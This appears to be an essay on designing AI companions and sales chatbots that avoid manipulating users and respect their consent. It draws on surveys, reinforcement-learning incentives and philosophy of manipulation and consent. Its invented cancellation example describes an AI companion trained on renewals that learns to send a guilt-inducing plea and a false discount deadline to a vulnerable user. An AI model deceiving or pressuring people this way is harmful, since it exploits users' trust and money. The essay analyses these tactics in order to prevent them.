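# Designing AI systems that do not manipulate people and that respect their consent

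## How an AI system can come to work on a person

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most chatbots in use today run on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. People use chatbots mainly to look things up and get work done. Some chatbots have a social job, such as keeping a lonely person company, flirting, selling a phone contract, raising money for a charity, or helping someone write to a date. The *operator* is the company that runs such a system and sets its goals. The *target* is the person whose beliefs, feelings or acts the system is trying to change.

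An operator that wants people to stay, pay or vote a certain way can count how many do and keep adjusting its AI system until the count rises. But the count rises equally whether a woman stays because she likes the service or because a message made her feel guilty about leaving. A system adjusted this way can end up manipulating people even if no one at the company wanted it to. Manipulation roughly means influencing people by trickery, by pressure or by getting around their reasoning, though philosophers dispute the exact definition.

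### Three settings

The most familiar case is the *AI companion*, a chatbot that sustains an ongoing friendly, romantic or sexual relationship with its user. Here the user and the target are the same person. She may choose the companion's name and character, but the operator sets the commercial goal, which is usually to keep her coming back and paying. Both can gain, since she gets company at any hour and the operator gets her subscription. IBTimes UK's *AI 'Dirty Talk' Is the New Dating Trend* reports figures from Appfigures, a firm that tracks app sales, showing that people have downloaded romantic and adult companion apps more than 165 million times since late 2022 and spent over $427 million in them. That is about $2.60 per download, so most people who install such an app probably pay little or nothing, and the operator's income depends on the minority who renew.

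A sales, campaign or fundraising agent has a narrower job. A shop, party or charity sets the goal, sometimes through a technology firm that runs the agent for it, and the target is a customer, voter or donor. That person often came for something else, such as a refund or a fact about a candidate, or never asked for the conversation. The organisation gains whenever the pitch works, even if the purchase, vote or gift is a bad one by the target's own standards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews research up to the end of 2025, concluded that AI-generated content can match human-written content at changing beliefs in experiments. It found that AI manipulation outside the laboratory is documented but not yet widespread.

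Voters also consult chatbots that no campaign controls. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports that 8% of US adults said in October 2026 that they used chatbots for information on that year's elections. Of those, 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote. Some voters therefore already seek a chatbot's advice on their vote unprompted. The question concerned assistants such as ChatGPT, so the result is not evidence that campaign agents work.

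In the remaining setting, one person uses an AI on another. For example, a man asks a chatbot to write messages that will win a woman over, or win her back. He sets the goal and gains if she answers warmly, and the operator gains from his fee or continued use. The woman is the target, though she may never have opened the app and may not know that it is involved. News Anyway's *AI Chatbot Relationship Advice Is Reshaping Intimacy, Experts Warn* (2026) retells a case from Business Insider. Lindsey Hall, a writer in Texas, asked the man she was seeing what he valued about their relationship, and his reply was so cold and formal to her that she suspected ChatGPT had written it. About five months in, she found a conversation in which he had told the chatbot that he was not proud of her, and they soon broke up. She had no way to check whether ChatGPT had written his earlier reply, and any rating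 he gave the chatbot would not have shown how the reply affected her.

A real product can fit more than one of these categories. A companion that recommends a paid upgrade is also a sales agent, and a user can ask her companion to draft a letter to her ex-husband. In Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), 11% of people who use chatbots socially or emotionally had used the bot to help explore who or what to vote for. A designer therefore has to identify the target of each function, and sometimes of each message.

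### How many people use AI companions

The best recent estimate is that 4% of US adults use chatbots for companionship. It comes from *Americans and AI 2026*, for which Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults for Pew Research Center in February 2026, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. About half of adults used chatbots at all, so the 4% amounts to 8% of chatbot users. More adults, 10%, used them for emotional support or advice. Both shares were higher among adults under 30, at 7% for companionship and 20% for support, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. Only 3% of adults used Character.ai, the one product on Pew's list known mainly for its invented characters.

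Other surveys give much larger numbers, and most of the gap seems to come from what they ask. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports that 35% of 1,000 adults had tried a companion app, including 10% who had done so only once and 8% who called themselves frequent users. Elon University counted 27% of adult internet users as having significant social or emotional interactions with a chatbot. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) lists amusement, advice on personal matters and company when lonely among this group's uses, so the 27% includes many people who would not say they had a companion. About a third of the group considered the chatbot a friend, or 9% of adult internet users. That is close to the result of a July 2026 YouGov poll, cited by News Anyway, in which 10% of Americans reported an ongoing friendship with a chatbot.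 A fair working estimate is between 4% and 10% of US adults, depending on whether the word used is "companionship" or "friendship".

Bengio and colleagues estimate that companion apps have tens of millions of users worldwide. Many are young. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In the median country, 33% had ever used AI for company or as a friend, according to Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais*, and those who had were about 70% higher in their odds of reporting a high level of loneliness. The researchers could not tell whether loneliness led to this use or resulted from it. They also did not draw random samples in 14 of the 16 countries, according to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026), so the 33% is a rough figure. The link with loneliness still matters to a designer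 because it suggests that a companion app's users include more than the usual share of people who would find it hard to stop using it.

Children younger than that use chatbots too. The JED Foundation, a mental-health charity, surveyed 5,500 American schoolchildren aged 9 to 17. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots for schoolwork and also as companions or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed, according to KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). So an operator is probably wrong to assume that all its users are adults.

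Rainie and Anderson (2026) found in *Human Purpose in Peril* that 22% of American users of language models said they had felt manipulated. The share who were actually manipulated may be different, because skilful manipulation can go unnoticed and some users may feel manipulated when a chatbot merely contradicts them.

### Training, reward and personas

A language model is a very large network of simple calculating units. The strengths of the connections between them, called *weights*, determine what text the model produces. In *pre-training*, which takes weeks or months, developers run an immense quantity of text through the network, and an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights whenever the model predicts the text badly. Because the text comes from across the internet, the resulting model can continue almost any kind of writing, including love letters, sales scripts and messages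 begging someone not to leave. It can therefore write text that puts emotional pressure on a reader before anyone gives it a particular job.

*Post-training* then shapes the model for a purpose. Developers may use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to produce replies similar to examples of good ones. Or they may use *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model generates replies, each reply gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score is called the *reward*, but the word does not imply that the model enjoys anything.

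What a model learns depends on how its replies are scored. For a mathematics problem, a program can check the answer. For conversation, developers commonly ask people which replies they prefer, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. An operator whose product is already in use has data that is easier to collect, such as thumbs-up ratings, minutes of conversation, donations and renewals. Each of these tracks something good up to a point. People tend to stay longer with a companion they like, for example. But these measures record what the person did, and the model's own messages helped cause it.

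Many operators never change the model's weights. As Bengio and colleagues explain, a finished product combines a model with other software (GPT-5 is a model, ChatGPT a system built around several), and one company can run a customer-service chatbot on another company's model. Such an operator shapes the chatbot's behavior mainly through the *system prompt*, a text that its software places before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. The prompt can give the model a persona, such as a playful woman of thirty called Mara who remembers the user's day, and a goal, such as talking users out of cancelling. Adding one sentence to the prompt is enough to make a companion chatbot try to keep users from leaving, without any further training.

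A convincing persona is not a sign of good care, either. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, August 2026) tested 28 AI agents in 20-turn conversations with a simulated user, under a fixed system prompt, and used other models to grade the conversations. Agents made for role-play ranked near the bottom. The most common failure across all the agents was responding warmly without giving real support.

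Even an operator that only writes prompts can end up optimising for subscriber retention. It can give half its users one prompt and half another, keep whichever retains more subscribers, and repeat the test every month. The product then drifts towards whatever keeps people paying, much as it would under reinforcement learning. Reminders, prices and the position of the cancel button can drift the same way. Because none of this changes the model's weights, a reviewer who inspects only the model will miss it.

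### An invented example: the cancellation

Suppose a companion app with a monthly subscription. The operator trains its model by RL, and the reward for a conversation is 1 if the user renews afterwards and 0 if she does not. One user is an adult who separated from her husband a few months ago and has talked to the companion about it most evenings. Late one night she writes that she is going to cancel. The model might produce any of four replies:

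- **A, the confirmation.** The companion accepts her decision and explains how to cancel.
- **B, the warning.** The companion points out that cancelling will delete her chat history. This is true.
- **C, the plea.** The companion tells her that it will be alone and hurt without her.
- **D, the false deadline.** The companion tells her that a discount ends tonight. No discount ends tonight.

The confirmation gives her what she asked for, and the operator loses a subscription. The false deadline is a lie about money. The warning about her chat history and the plea are harder to classify. She may well want to know that she will lose a history covering months of her life, and she might be angry to find out afterwards. But the operator chose to make cancelling delete the history, and the model may have learned to give the warning only because it stops people from leaving. The plea contains nothing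 that would help her judge whether the service is worth its price. It reaches her near midnight, just after a separation, and nobody at the company has grounds for believing that the model will be lonely.

Now give the replies some invented success rates. Say that 5% of users in her position renew after the confirmation, 25% after the warning, 40% after the plea and 50% after the false deadline. If the model starts out choosing each reply equally often, its average reward is

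$$\frac{0.05 + 0.25 + 0.40 + 0.50}{4} = 0.30.$$

RL makes replies that earn above-average reward more likely, so at first the model sends the plea and the false deadline more often, and the confirmation and the warning less often. This raises the average reward. Once the average passes 0.40, the plea falls below it and becomes less likely too. If training runs long enough, the model will send the false deadline nearly every time, for an average reward of 0.50. The reward doesn't depend on whether a reply is true or serves her interest. It also doesn't change if she discovers the lie a week later and feels cheated, because it is fixed once she renews.

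### What a designer has to decide

Anyone who builds or evaluates such an app has to answer the following questions in order, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. Which of the four replies are manipulative, and what separates them from honest persuasion?
2. Has the user validly agreed to a relationship with this system, and to its attempts to influence her? What would she have to know, and how easily must she be able to stop?
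3. Does the design treat her as a person whose wish to leave counts, or as an account to retain?
4. What should the system maximise, if renewals pay for pleas and false deadlines?
5. How can developers train a model to offer true and relevant reasons and then accept the answer?
6. How should a companion begin, deepen and end its contact with someone, including on the night she cancels?
7. What does the operator owe to people who never chose the app, such as the husband, if she asks the companion to help her win him back?
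8. How can testers catch the plea and the false deadline before release, and notice if they creep in afterwards?
9. Which of these choices has the law already made?

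## Telling manipulation from persuasion

Whether the companion's warning and its plea count as manipulation depends on which account of manipulation is right. Most philosophers start by placing manipulation between two other kinds of influence. *Rational persuasion* gives a person true and relevant reasons that she can weigh. *Coercion* uses a threat so strong that giving in is the only sensible choice, as when a thief holds a gun to someone's head. But not every influence between these two is manipulation. A man who wears his best suit on a first date offers neither a reason nor a threat, and few people would call him a manipulator.

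The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised in March 2026) is the best survey of attempts to draw the line more exactly. Robert Noggle, who wrote it, defends one of the accounts but also gives the objections to it.

### Five accounts

The old idea that manipulation bypasses reason fits very little of what people ordinarily call manipulation. It fits the popular image of subliminal advertising, in which a message flashes by too fast to notice and the viewer buys a Coke without thinking about it. But someone whose friend sulks to get his way may think hard about whether to give in. If the definition is loosened to cover any non-rational influence, it becomes too broad. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs may frighten a smoker without telling him anything new, yet they are not obviously manipulative. And if fear counts as rational when the danger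 is real, we still have to ask which emotional appeals are manipulative.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, proposed that manipulation is hidden influence. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they defined online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. Their account works well for a shop that lists a very expensive option first so that the next one looks cheap, since a customer who spotted the trick could allow for it. It works less well for guilt trips because, as Jongepier and Klenk (2022) point out in *Online manipulation*, a person can know that someone is guilt-tripping her and still feel guilty and act on it. Some defenders reply that the intention must be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing. Others reclassify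 open pressure as a mild form of coercion, which preserves the definition but still leaves designers to decide how to handle guilt trips.

Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery. On his account, beliefs, desires and emotions have standards, and a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of them. For example, a belief should be true, fear should match the danger, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and making him jealous without cause, and someone who makes a friend feel guiltier than she should is also manipulating her. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a possible counterexample, in which a husband who cooks terribly tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he made. If he means it, she believes nothing false, her alarm is appropriate, and his threat gives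 her a real reason to eat.

That case suggests an account based on pressure. A 1986 book on informed consent by Faden, Beauchamp and King, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes it to stay on good terms. Treating pressure short of coercion as manipulation also explains why nagging and sulking count. It doesn't explain Iago, who mostly works by deceit, and most writers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one way to manipulate. Manipulation could be defined as either trickery or pressure, but that wouldn't explain why the same word covers both. Noggle's latest answer is that both induce mistakes, because pressure gets people to act against their better judgement, but the wife who eats the awful lunch may be choosing sensibly.

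Klenk thinks all these accounts misidentify what makes influence manipulative. He defines manipulation as negligent influence, in which the manipulator chooses a method because it works, without caring whether it reveals good reasons to the target. This covers Iago, the sulking friend and the husband. Klenk also counts it as manipulation when a politician who cares nothing for the environment and only wants to win gives voters sound arguments for protecting it. Many people will find this verdict the hardest to accept, since the voters got good arguments and could check them. Jongepier and Klenk concede that the account may depart too far from ordinary usage, and they ask whether people owe each other this kind of care in every setting.

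Perhaps no definition will fit every case. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that manipulation is a cluster of features, none of them necessary, with no sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill's advice is more useful to a designer. She suggests identifying the feature of the influence that prompts the complaint and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem.

### When nobody knows what the model intends

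Most of these accounts were written about people, and many of them mention the manipulator's intentions. This makes them hard to apply to language models, or to any algorithm that keeps whichever messages or page designs sell best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such an algorithm could easily settle on tactics that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. It is unclear whether the algorithm itself manipulates anyone.

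The accounts based on bypassing reason, hidden influence and pressure apply fairly well to AI systems, because they can be stated in terms of what happens to the target. Noggle's 1996 account is harder to apply, because it depends on what the influencer takes the proper standards to be, and it is unclear whether a language model takes anything to be a proper standard. A version that uses objective standards avoids this problem, since whether a belief is false or guilt is out of proportion does not depend on what the model represents internally. Klenk's account defines manipulation by carelessness and requires no aim to mislead, but it is odd to call a system careless if it could never have taken care.

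Even without intentions of its own, a system may count as manipulative if its designer did not take enough care to prevent manipulation. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) similarly suggests that a designer's intention could count as the system's, or that foreseeable harm could stand in for intention, as it does in negligence. Human cases also suggest that conscious intention isn't essential. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, which seems to be their purpose, though she would sincerely deny it.

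Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, break the question into four parts: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an *incentive* to produce some effect on a person if doing so increases its reward in training. To find incentives, Carroll and colleagues draw a diagram of causes. If there is a path from the system's action to its reward that runs through some state of the user, the system has an incentive to control that state. In the cancellation example one such path is

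$$\text{plea} \rightarrow \text{her guilt} \rightarrow \text{renewal} \rightarrow \text{reward}.$$

The system could also influence the user by giving her an accurate belief that the service is good value, so an incentive to influence her is not necessarily an incentive to manipulate her. A system may also fail to act on an incentive, for example because it had too little training to learn that pleas work.

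*Intent* is meant to separate systems that reliably act on such incentives from those that produce the behaviour by accident. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective, which does not require consciousness. One rough test is whether the system would act differently if the behaviour had different effects. Developers could retrain the companion in a setting where pleas no longer bring renewals and see whether the pleas stop.

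*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires it. They call influence persuasion if she is aware of it and meaningfully accepts it, and coercion if she is aware of it but doesn't accept it. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) observe in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that covertness is a good rough sign of manipulation, but that relying on it alone misses emotional pressure applied openly, such as guilt trips.

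*Harm* usually means that the person ends up worse off than she would have been without the system's action. Choosing the comparison is difficult, because a user who stayed might otherwise have cancelled and felt relieved, or cancelled and come back a week later. A rule against all influence would avoid that question, but it would also forbid a tutoring system from ordering maths exercises in a way meant to change what students believe.

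A definition of manipulation is more useful to designers if it leaves out intent. There is no agreed way to measure intent, and several proposed methods require knowing what the model expects its actions to do, which developers cannot simply read off a language model. Designers can, however, read the messages, look at the reward and ask users what they understood. Carroll and colleagues give a good argument for including intent. A system that tries out replies at random may manipulate someone once by accident, and calling that manipulation seems too harsh. But intent matters much less for deciding what to fix than for deciding whom to punish, because the user has read the system's plea to renew either way, and if she renews, training will make the next plea more likely.

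### A taxonomy of mechanisms

A designer also needs to know how to recognise manipulation in a transcript. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper led by researchers at Google DeepMind, defines manipulation without requiring intent. Under its definition, an AI output is manipulative if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what people do, believe or prefer by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in a way that is likely to degrade their decision-making. This covers both a chatbot's own messages and text that one person generates with AI and sends to another.

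El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish *outcome harm*, which comes from what a person ends up doing, from *process harm*, which manipulation does to her decision-making whatever she does. Honest persuasion can still lead to outcome harm, as when an AI gives someone sound reasons to eat more healthily and she goes on to develop an eating disorder. A woman talked into renewing a subscription by a false deadline may be glad of it a month later, but she still decided on the basis of a lie. The distinction helps designers because developers can often see the process in the text, while outcomes are hard to predict and differ from user to user. Advice to count calories, for example, is good for some people and dangerous for someone already underweight.

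Their taxonomy groups the features that make AI systems more persuasive into six mechanisms, ranked by how likely each is to harm the decision-making process.

| Mechanism | Examples | Risk of process harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Claiming to be human or sentient; false expertise | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Guilt, fearmongering, gaslighting, threats | Higher |
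| Anthropomorphism | A human name; simulated emotion | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Flattery; claims to depend on the user emotionally | Intermediate |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Defaults; framing; cherry-picked facts | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Remembering the user; adapting to her mood | Lower |

Personalisation comes last because fitting a good argument to a person's interests does not reduce her autonomy, and may even be part of giving her reasons properly. But it makes other mechanisms stronger. For example, a system that knows a user is anxious can frighten her more effectively. El-Sayed and colleagues say the ranking is not an exact science. It comes from a literature review and workshops, not from an experiment comparing the six mechanisms, so it is best used as a checklist. They also warn that real conversations mix good and bad methods, as when a fitness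 coach cites solid evidence about exercise and then shames the client about her body. A reviewer should therefore judge each move in a conversation separately, or the honest parts will hide the manipulative ones.

### Judging the four replies

Each account gives a somewhat different answer on the cancellation.

| Account | Confirmation | Warning | Plea | False deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken strictly | No | No | No | No |
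| Hidden influence | No | Only if a hidden motive counts | Doubtful | Yes |
| Trickery | No | Only if it misleads her | Yes | Yes |
| Pressure | No | Perhaps, through the deletion rule | Yes | Only through the hurry |
| Klenk's negligence | No | Yes, if renewals explain it | Yes | Yes |

A false deadline is manipulative, but a strict definition of manipulation as influence that bypasses reason doesn't cover it, because the user reasons perfectly well from a false premise. That is a good reason not to use the strict definition.

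The plea is manipulative too. Of the other accounts, only the one that defines manipulation as hidden influence might exclude it, since the user can see that the companion is trying to keep her, but guilt trips are the standard counterexample to that account. The plea also matches several entries in the taxonomy, because it plays on guilt, claims emotional dependence on her, and implies that the software has feelings. Even if she knows she is talking to a program, the plea is still manipulative because it would work by producing guilt that doesn't fit the situation.

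The accounts disagree more about the warning. It is true and relevant to her decision, but on Klenk's account it is still manipulative, like the politician's good arguments, if the model learned to give it only because it raises renewals. That standard is too strict for a single message. A plain warning, given once, makes her better able to decide and is not manipulative, however the model learned to give it. It becomes manipulative if the companion keeps repeating it, dwells on her happiest memories to make the loss seem larger, or leaves out that she can download a copy first. Carroll and colleagues note that true statements can mislead, as when someone tells a friend about real, recent crashes to keep him off a plane.

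The rule that cancelling deletes the history is manipulative if the operator adopted it only to make leaving painful, and an honest warning about the deletion doesn't excuse that. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, distinguishes changing a person's state of mind from changing her situation so that she has to do what the manipulator wants. Such a rule manipulates the user's situation. In Noggle's example, borrowed from Joel Rudinow, a man whom a psychiatric clinic refuses to admit climbs a water tower so that the police will bring him in. The admitting officer isn't fooled but has to take him anyway.

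A designer can apply all this to any message that pushes a person towards a choice by asking four questions:

1. Is the message true, and are the things that she will naturally infer from it true, including about the system itself?
2. Does it help her judge the choice, and give each point roughly the weight it deserves?
3. Does it make refusing unpleasant through guilt, nagging or a sudden loss of warmth?
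4. Would the system still send it if it had no effect on renewals?

Failing any of the first three is enough to call the message manipulative. The fourth is about the system that selects messages, so answering it requires the reward and the records of past tests, not just a transcript. Failing the fourth does not make a true and useful warning manipulative, but the warning is honest only by luck, because the same training would favour a more frightening version as soon as one brought in more renewals.

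### If everything influences people, why single this out?

An AI companion has to speak in some tone, and any tone will affect people. Even the confirmation could be friendly or curt, and a friendly one might bring some users back. So it can seem arbitrary to object to the plea but not to warmth in general.

Philosophers have had this argument about *nudges*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's term for subtle, non-coercive changes in how a choice is presented, meant to help people choose better. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to accept an operation if the surgeon says that 90% survive it than if he says that 10% die. The surgeon has to put one of the figures first, and a school cafeteria has to put something at eye level. Defenders of nudges argue that if some framing is unavoidable, it can't be manipulative to pick one deliberately.

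The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into one another. Jones, on his way to a job interview, notices a rival for the same job standing by the door and deliberately bumps him out onto the platform just as the doors close. Jones can't defend this by saying that some bumping was inevitable.

This refutes the excuse, but it doesn't show that every deliberate framing is manipulative. Philosophers disagree about which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. Klenk considers even a cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level manipulative, while others would consider him merely helpful. Designers can avoid this dispute in many conversations. A surgeon can give both figures, and a companion can tell a user what she would lose by cancelling and what she would save.

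El-Sayed and colleagues point out that rapport makes people more receptive to good arguments as well as to manipulation, so a reviewer can't conclude much from warmth alone. The reviewer should worry when the warmth depends on what the user decides. The companion is using warmth to pressure the user if it becomes tender only when she mentions cancelling, or cold once she has cancelled, but not if it is equally kind whether she says she is staying or leaving.

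Romance is a harder case. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that courtship often involves manipulation, and may even require it, and that people have no reasonable objection to this. One might defend an AI companion's flirting in the same way. But lovers generally know that manipulation is part of courtship, and an adult who enjoys a flirtatious character has not thereby agreed to let it use flirtation to sell her an upgrade.

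### Is manipulation always wrong?

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb, and it would be strange to say that he should have let the bomb go off. Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, thinks that a manipulative act can be good, for example when someone manipulates a spouse into avoiding a serious health risk. Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is typically bad, because he counts much ordinary tact as manipulation.

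A more common view is that manipulation always counts against an act, though weightier reasons can justify the act. Marcia Baron's version seems better. She holds that there is a presumption against manipulation, which a great enough good can outweigh and which sometimes doesn't apply at all, as with a feint in sport or a play that works on the audience's feelings.

The reason for the presumption against manipulation is less settled. Harm can't fully explain it, since people object to being manipulated even for their own good. Many writers say that manipulation undermines autonomy, but Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. Others say that manipulation treats people as devices to operate. A designer doesn't have to settle this to see that keeping a customer subscribed is not the kind of good that could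 outweigh the presumption.

Helping the user is a more serious justification. Suppose she left her husband because he was violent, and one night she tells the companion she is thinking of going back. A false story about him might stop her, and many people would forgive the lie if nothing else would stop her. But the companion could also remind her of what she wrote the week she left and ask whether anything has changed.

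## Judging whether consent is valid

An operator accused of manipulating its users may reply that they all agreed to it by accepting its terms before the first message. This defense works only if the agreement was *valid consent*, meaning agreement that makes an otherwise wrongful act permissible. For example, a patient's consent makes it permissible for a dentist to drill her tooth, which would otherwise be assault.

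The usual explanation is that consent waives a right. People have rights against others touching them, entering their homes or taking their money, and by consenting they waive one of these rights for a particular person and act. *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (Dougherty, 2013) gives the example of a customer who lets a hairdresser touch her hair but no other part of her, and who can withdraw permission at any time during the haircut.

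So a designer should first ask which of the user's rights is at stake. A chatbot cannot touch her, but it can violate her rights over her money and private information, and plausibly a right not to receive unwanted sexual messages. *Lies, Control, and Consent* (Bromwich and Millum, 2018) adds a duty not to interfere with decisions that are someone else's to make. A companion chatbot that lied to a user while she was deciding whether to renew her subscription would breach that duty even if it never charged her card.

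### The conditions

Writers on medicine usually divide informed consent into five elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the consent itself. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, think this list relies too heavily on malpractice law. A doctor having a procedure she knows well can give informed consent without being told anything. On their account, a person gives informed consent when she intentionally authorises someone to do something, substantially understands what she is authorising, and is substantially free of other people's control.

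Someone who authorises an act uses her own authority to give another person the right to do it, and takes on some responsibility for the result. She has to understand that she is doing this. A patient who submits because the doctor has given an order has not authorised the treatment, just as a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal has not authorised the spanking.

Faden and Beauchamp distinguish consent that authorises something from consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules. In one of their examples, nineteen-year-old Carol thinks carefully and gives a kidney to her injured twin, in a state where nobody under twenty-one can legally consent to surgery. She authorises the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. When hospital staff talk of "consenting the patient", they mean getting a signature, which can satisfy the rules even if the patient hasn't authorised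 anything. A click on "I agree" is consent of this second kind. It may help the operator in court, but it is very weak evidence that the user authorised anything.

For an AI system, valid consent requires five conditions. One is *competence*, the ability to make the decision in question, which small children and very drunk people lack. Faden and Beauchamp describe judgements of competence as a gate because these judgements determine whose consent it is appropriate to seek.

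*Understanding* means grasping what one is authorising. Philosophers disagree about whether a fair chance to understand is enough for valid consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that some hold a patient responsible for her own misunderstanding if she ignores a simple explanation, but that a doctor who notices that a patient has misunderstood a serious risk should still make some effort to explain again. Operators can notice misunderstandings too. A user who asks her AI companion what it did at the weekend may be playing along, or she may have misunderstood something important.

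*Freedom from controlling influence* rules out agreement that someone obtained by a serious threat or a decisive lie. It doesn't rule out all influence, since a person can still validly consent on a friend's advice.

*Specificity* matters because people consent to an act under some description. Tilton and Ichikawa (2021), in *Not What I Agreed To*, imagine a householder who invites visitors in at the front door. If the visitors come back in the middle of the night and enter without knocking, her earlier invitation doesn't cover that entry.

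The last condition is the *power to withdraw*. A patient who has agreed to a treatment several times can still change her mind, and from then on the treatment is impermissible. A refusal also has to meet fewer conditions than consent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who refuses a safe and useful operation because he has misunderstood the facts. His refusal is not informed, but doctors still may not force the operation on him. The operator of an AI companion should likewise let a user cancel an annual plan even when she is too drunk to validly consent to buying one.

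### The deal-breaker argument

Philosophers have examined deception and consent most closely in the case of sex. Dougherty, in *Deception and Consent*, recounts the marriage of Ana Margarita Martinez, a Florida woman who believed that her husband was a fellow Cuban dissident. He was a spy, and a few days after he disappeared, he appeared on television in Havana. She sued the Cuban government, arguing among other things that the fraud had kept her from validly consenting to sex with him. Cuba did not contest the suit, and she won millions of dollars.

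Dougherty argues that even smaller lies, such as a man lying about his age or job to get someone into bed, can void consent. Many people would side with Martinez but think these lies are merely sleazy. Dougherty's argument depends on the idea of a *deal-breaker*, a fact about an encounter that would make the person unwilling to go ahead if they knew it.

1. It is seriously wrong to have sex with someone without her valid consent.
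2. Anyone who deceives another person into sex has sex with her without her valid consent.
3. Therefore it is seriously wrong to deceive another person into sex.

Deceiving someone "into sex" here means deceiving her about a deal-breaker. A man who pretends to like a stranger's umbrella to start a conversation has not deceived her into sex if knowing his real opinion of it would not have changed her later decision to have sex with him.

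Dougherty supports premise 1 by pointing out that some rights matter more than others, and that people care a great deal about who has sexual contact with them. Sex with a comatose patient is seriously wrong even if it leaves no injury and she never finds out, which counts against the rival view he considers, that harm explains the wrong. The premise is about physical contact, so it doesn't show that tricking someone into an erotic chat with a program is nearly as bad as tricking her into sex.

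Premise 2 rests on a claim about consent in general, which does apply to chatbots. Dougherty gives three arguments for it.

One argument is that nobody can say which facts about a sexual encounter matter without telling other people what to value in sex. In one example, Victoria wants to sleep only with someone who shares her love of peace and nature. Chloe is a soldier whose only interest in animals is hunting or eating them, but she tells Victoria that she loves animals and was in a war zone as a humanitarian. If Victoria cares about this, then by this argument nobody else gets to call it trivial.

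In one analogy, Aisha wants to leave her Chihuahua in a friend's flat. She knows that he loathes Chihuahuas, so she tells him that her dog is a Great Dane. He gives her the key and finds the Chihuahua when he comes home. Aisha can't defend herself by saying that he had agreed to let in her dog.

Dougherty makes the most ambitious argument, a theory of what consent covers. On this theory, people waive only the rights they intend to waive, and their intentions have unspoken limits. Someone who wants a puppy doesn't intend to get a rabid one, even if rabies never crosses her mind. Dougherty concludes that consent covers an event only if the person would still accept it whichever of its features she knew about. Consent can therefore fail even when nobody has lied. Suppose Candace asks to store some antique skis in Courtney's basement and Courtney agrees, but neither knows that the skis once belonged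 to Stalin. If Courtney would have refused had she known, her consent was not valid. Dougherty accepts this result, and says that Candace is blameless because she had no way of knowing.

### The replies

English and American law traditionally separates deception about the act itself from deception about the inducement, the reasons for agreeing to it. A man who passes off sex as a medical procedure deceives a woman about the act, and she has not consented. A man who pretends to want a long relationship deceives her only about the inducement, so on this view her consent is valid, although he may have wronged her in another way. But as Dougherty explains, nobody has found a principled way to decide what counts as part of the act. If the act is "sex with a married man", then a lie about being single is a lie about the act. In *Sexual Deception*, Özbe still gives the distinction a modest role,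 arguing that deception about the inducement makes sex a serious wrong only if it hides a strong deal-breaker.

The idea that deal-breakers vary in strength comes from *How not to think about the ethics of deceiving into sex* (Manson, 2017). Suppose a woman would rather not sleep with older men, and an older man dyes his hair. Had she known his age, she would have said no, though on a slightly different evening she might have said yes. Suppose instead that a devout woman would rather die than sleep with anyone outside her religion, and her lover lies about his. Manson thinks deception can vary by degree in the same way as coercion, where mild pressure doesn't make a choice involuntary but a gun does.

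Manson also objects that people usually consent to a particular person, based on certain assumptions, rather than to anyone who fits a description. For example, a woman leaves out a parcel of clothes labelled for Bob, who she thinks is homeless but is actually a well-paid professor who dresses badly. Bob does not wrong her by taking the parcel, but he would have if she had instead labelled it as free clothes for the homeless.

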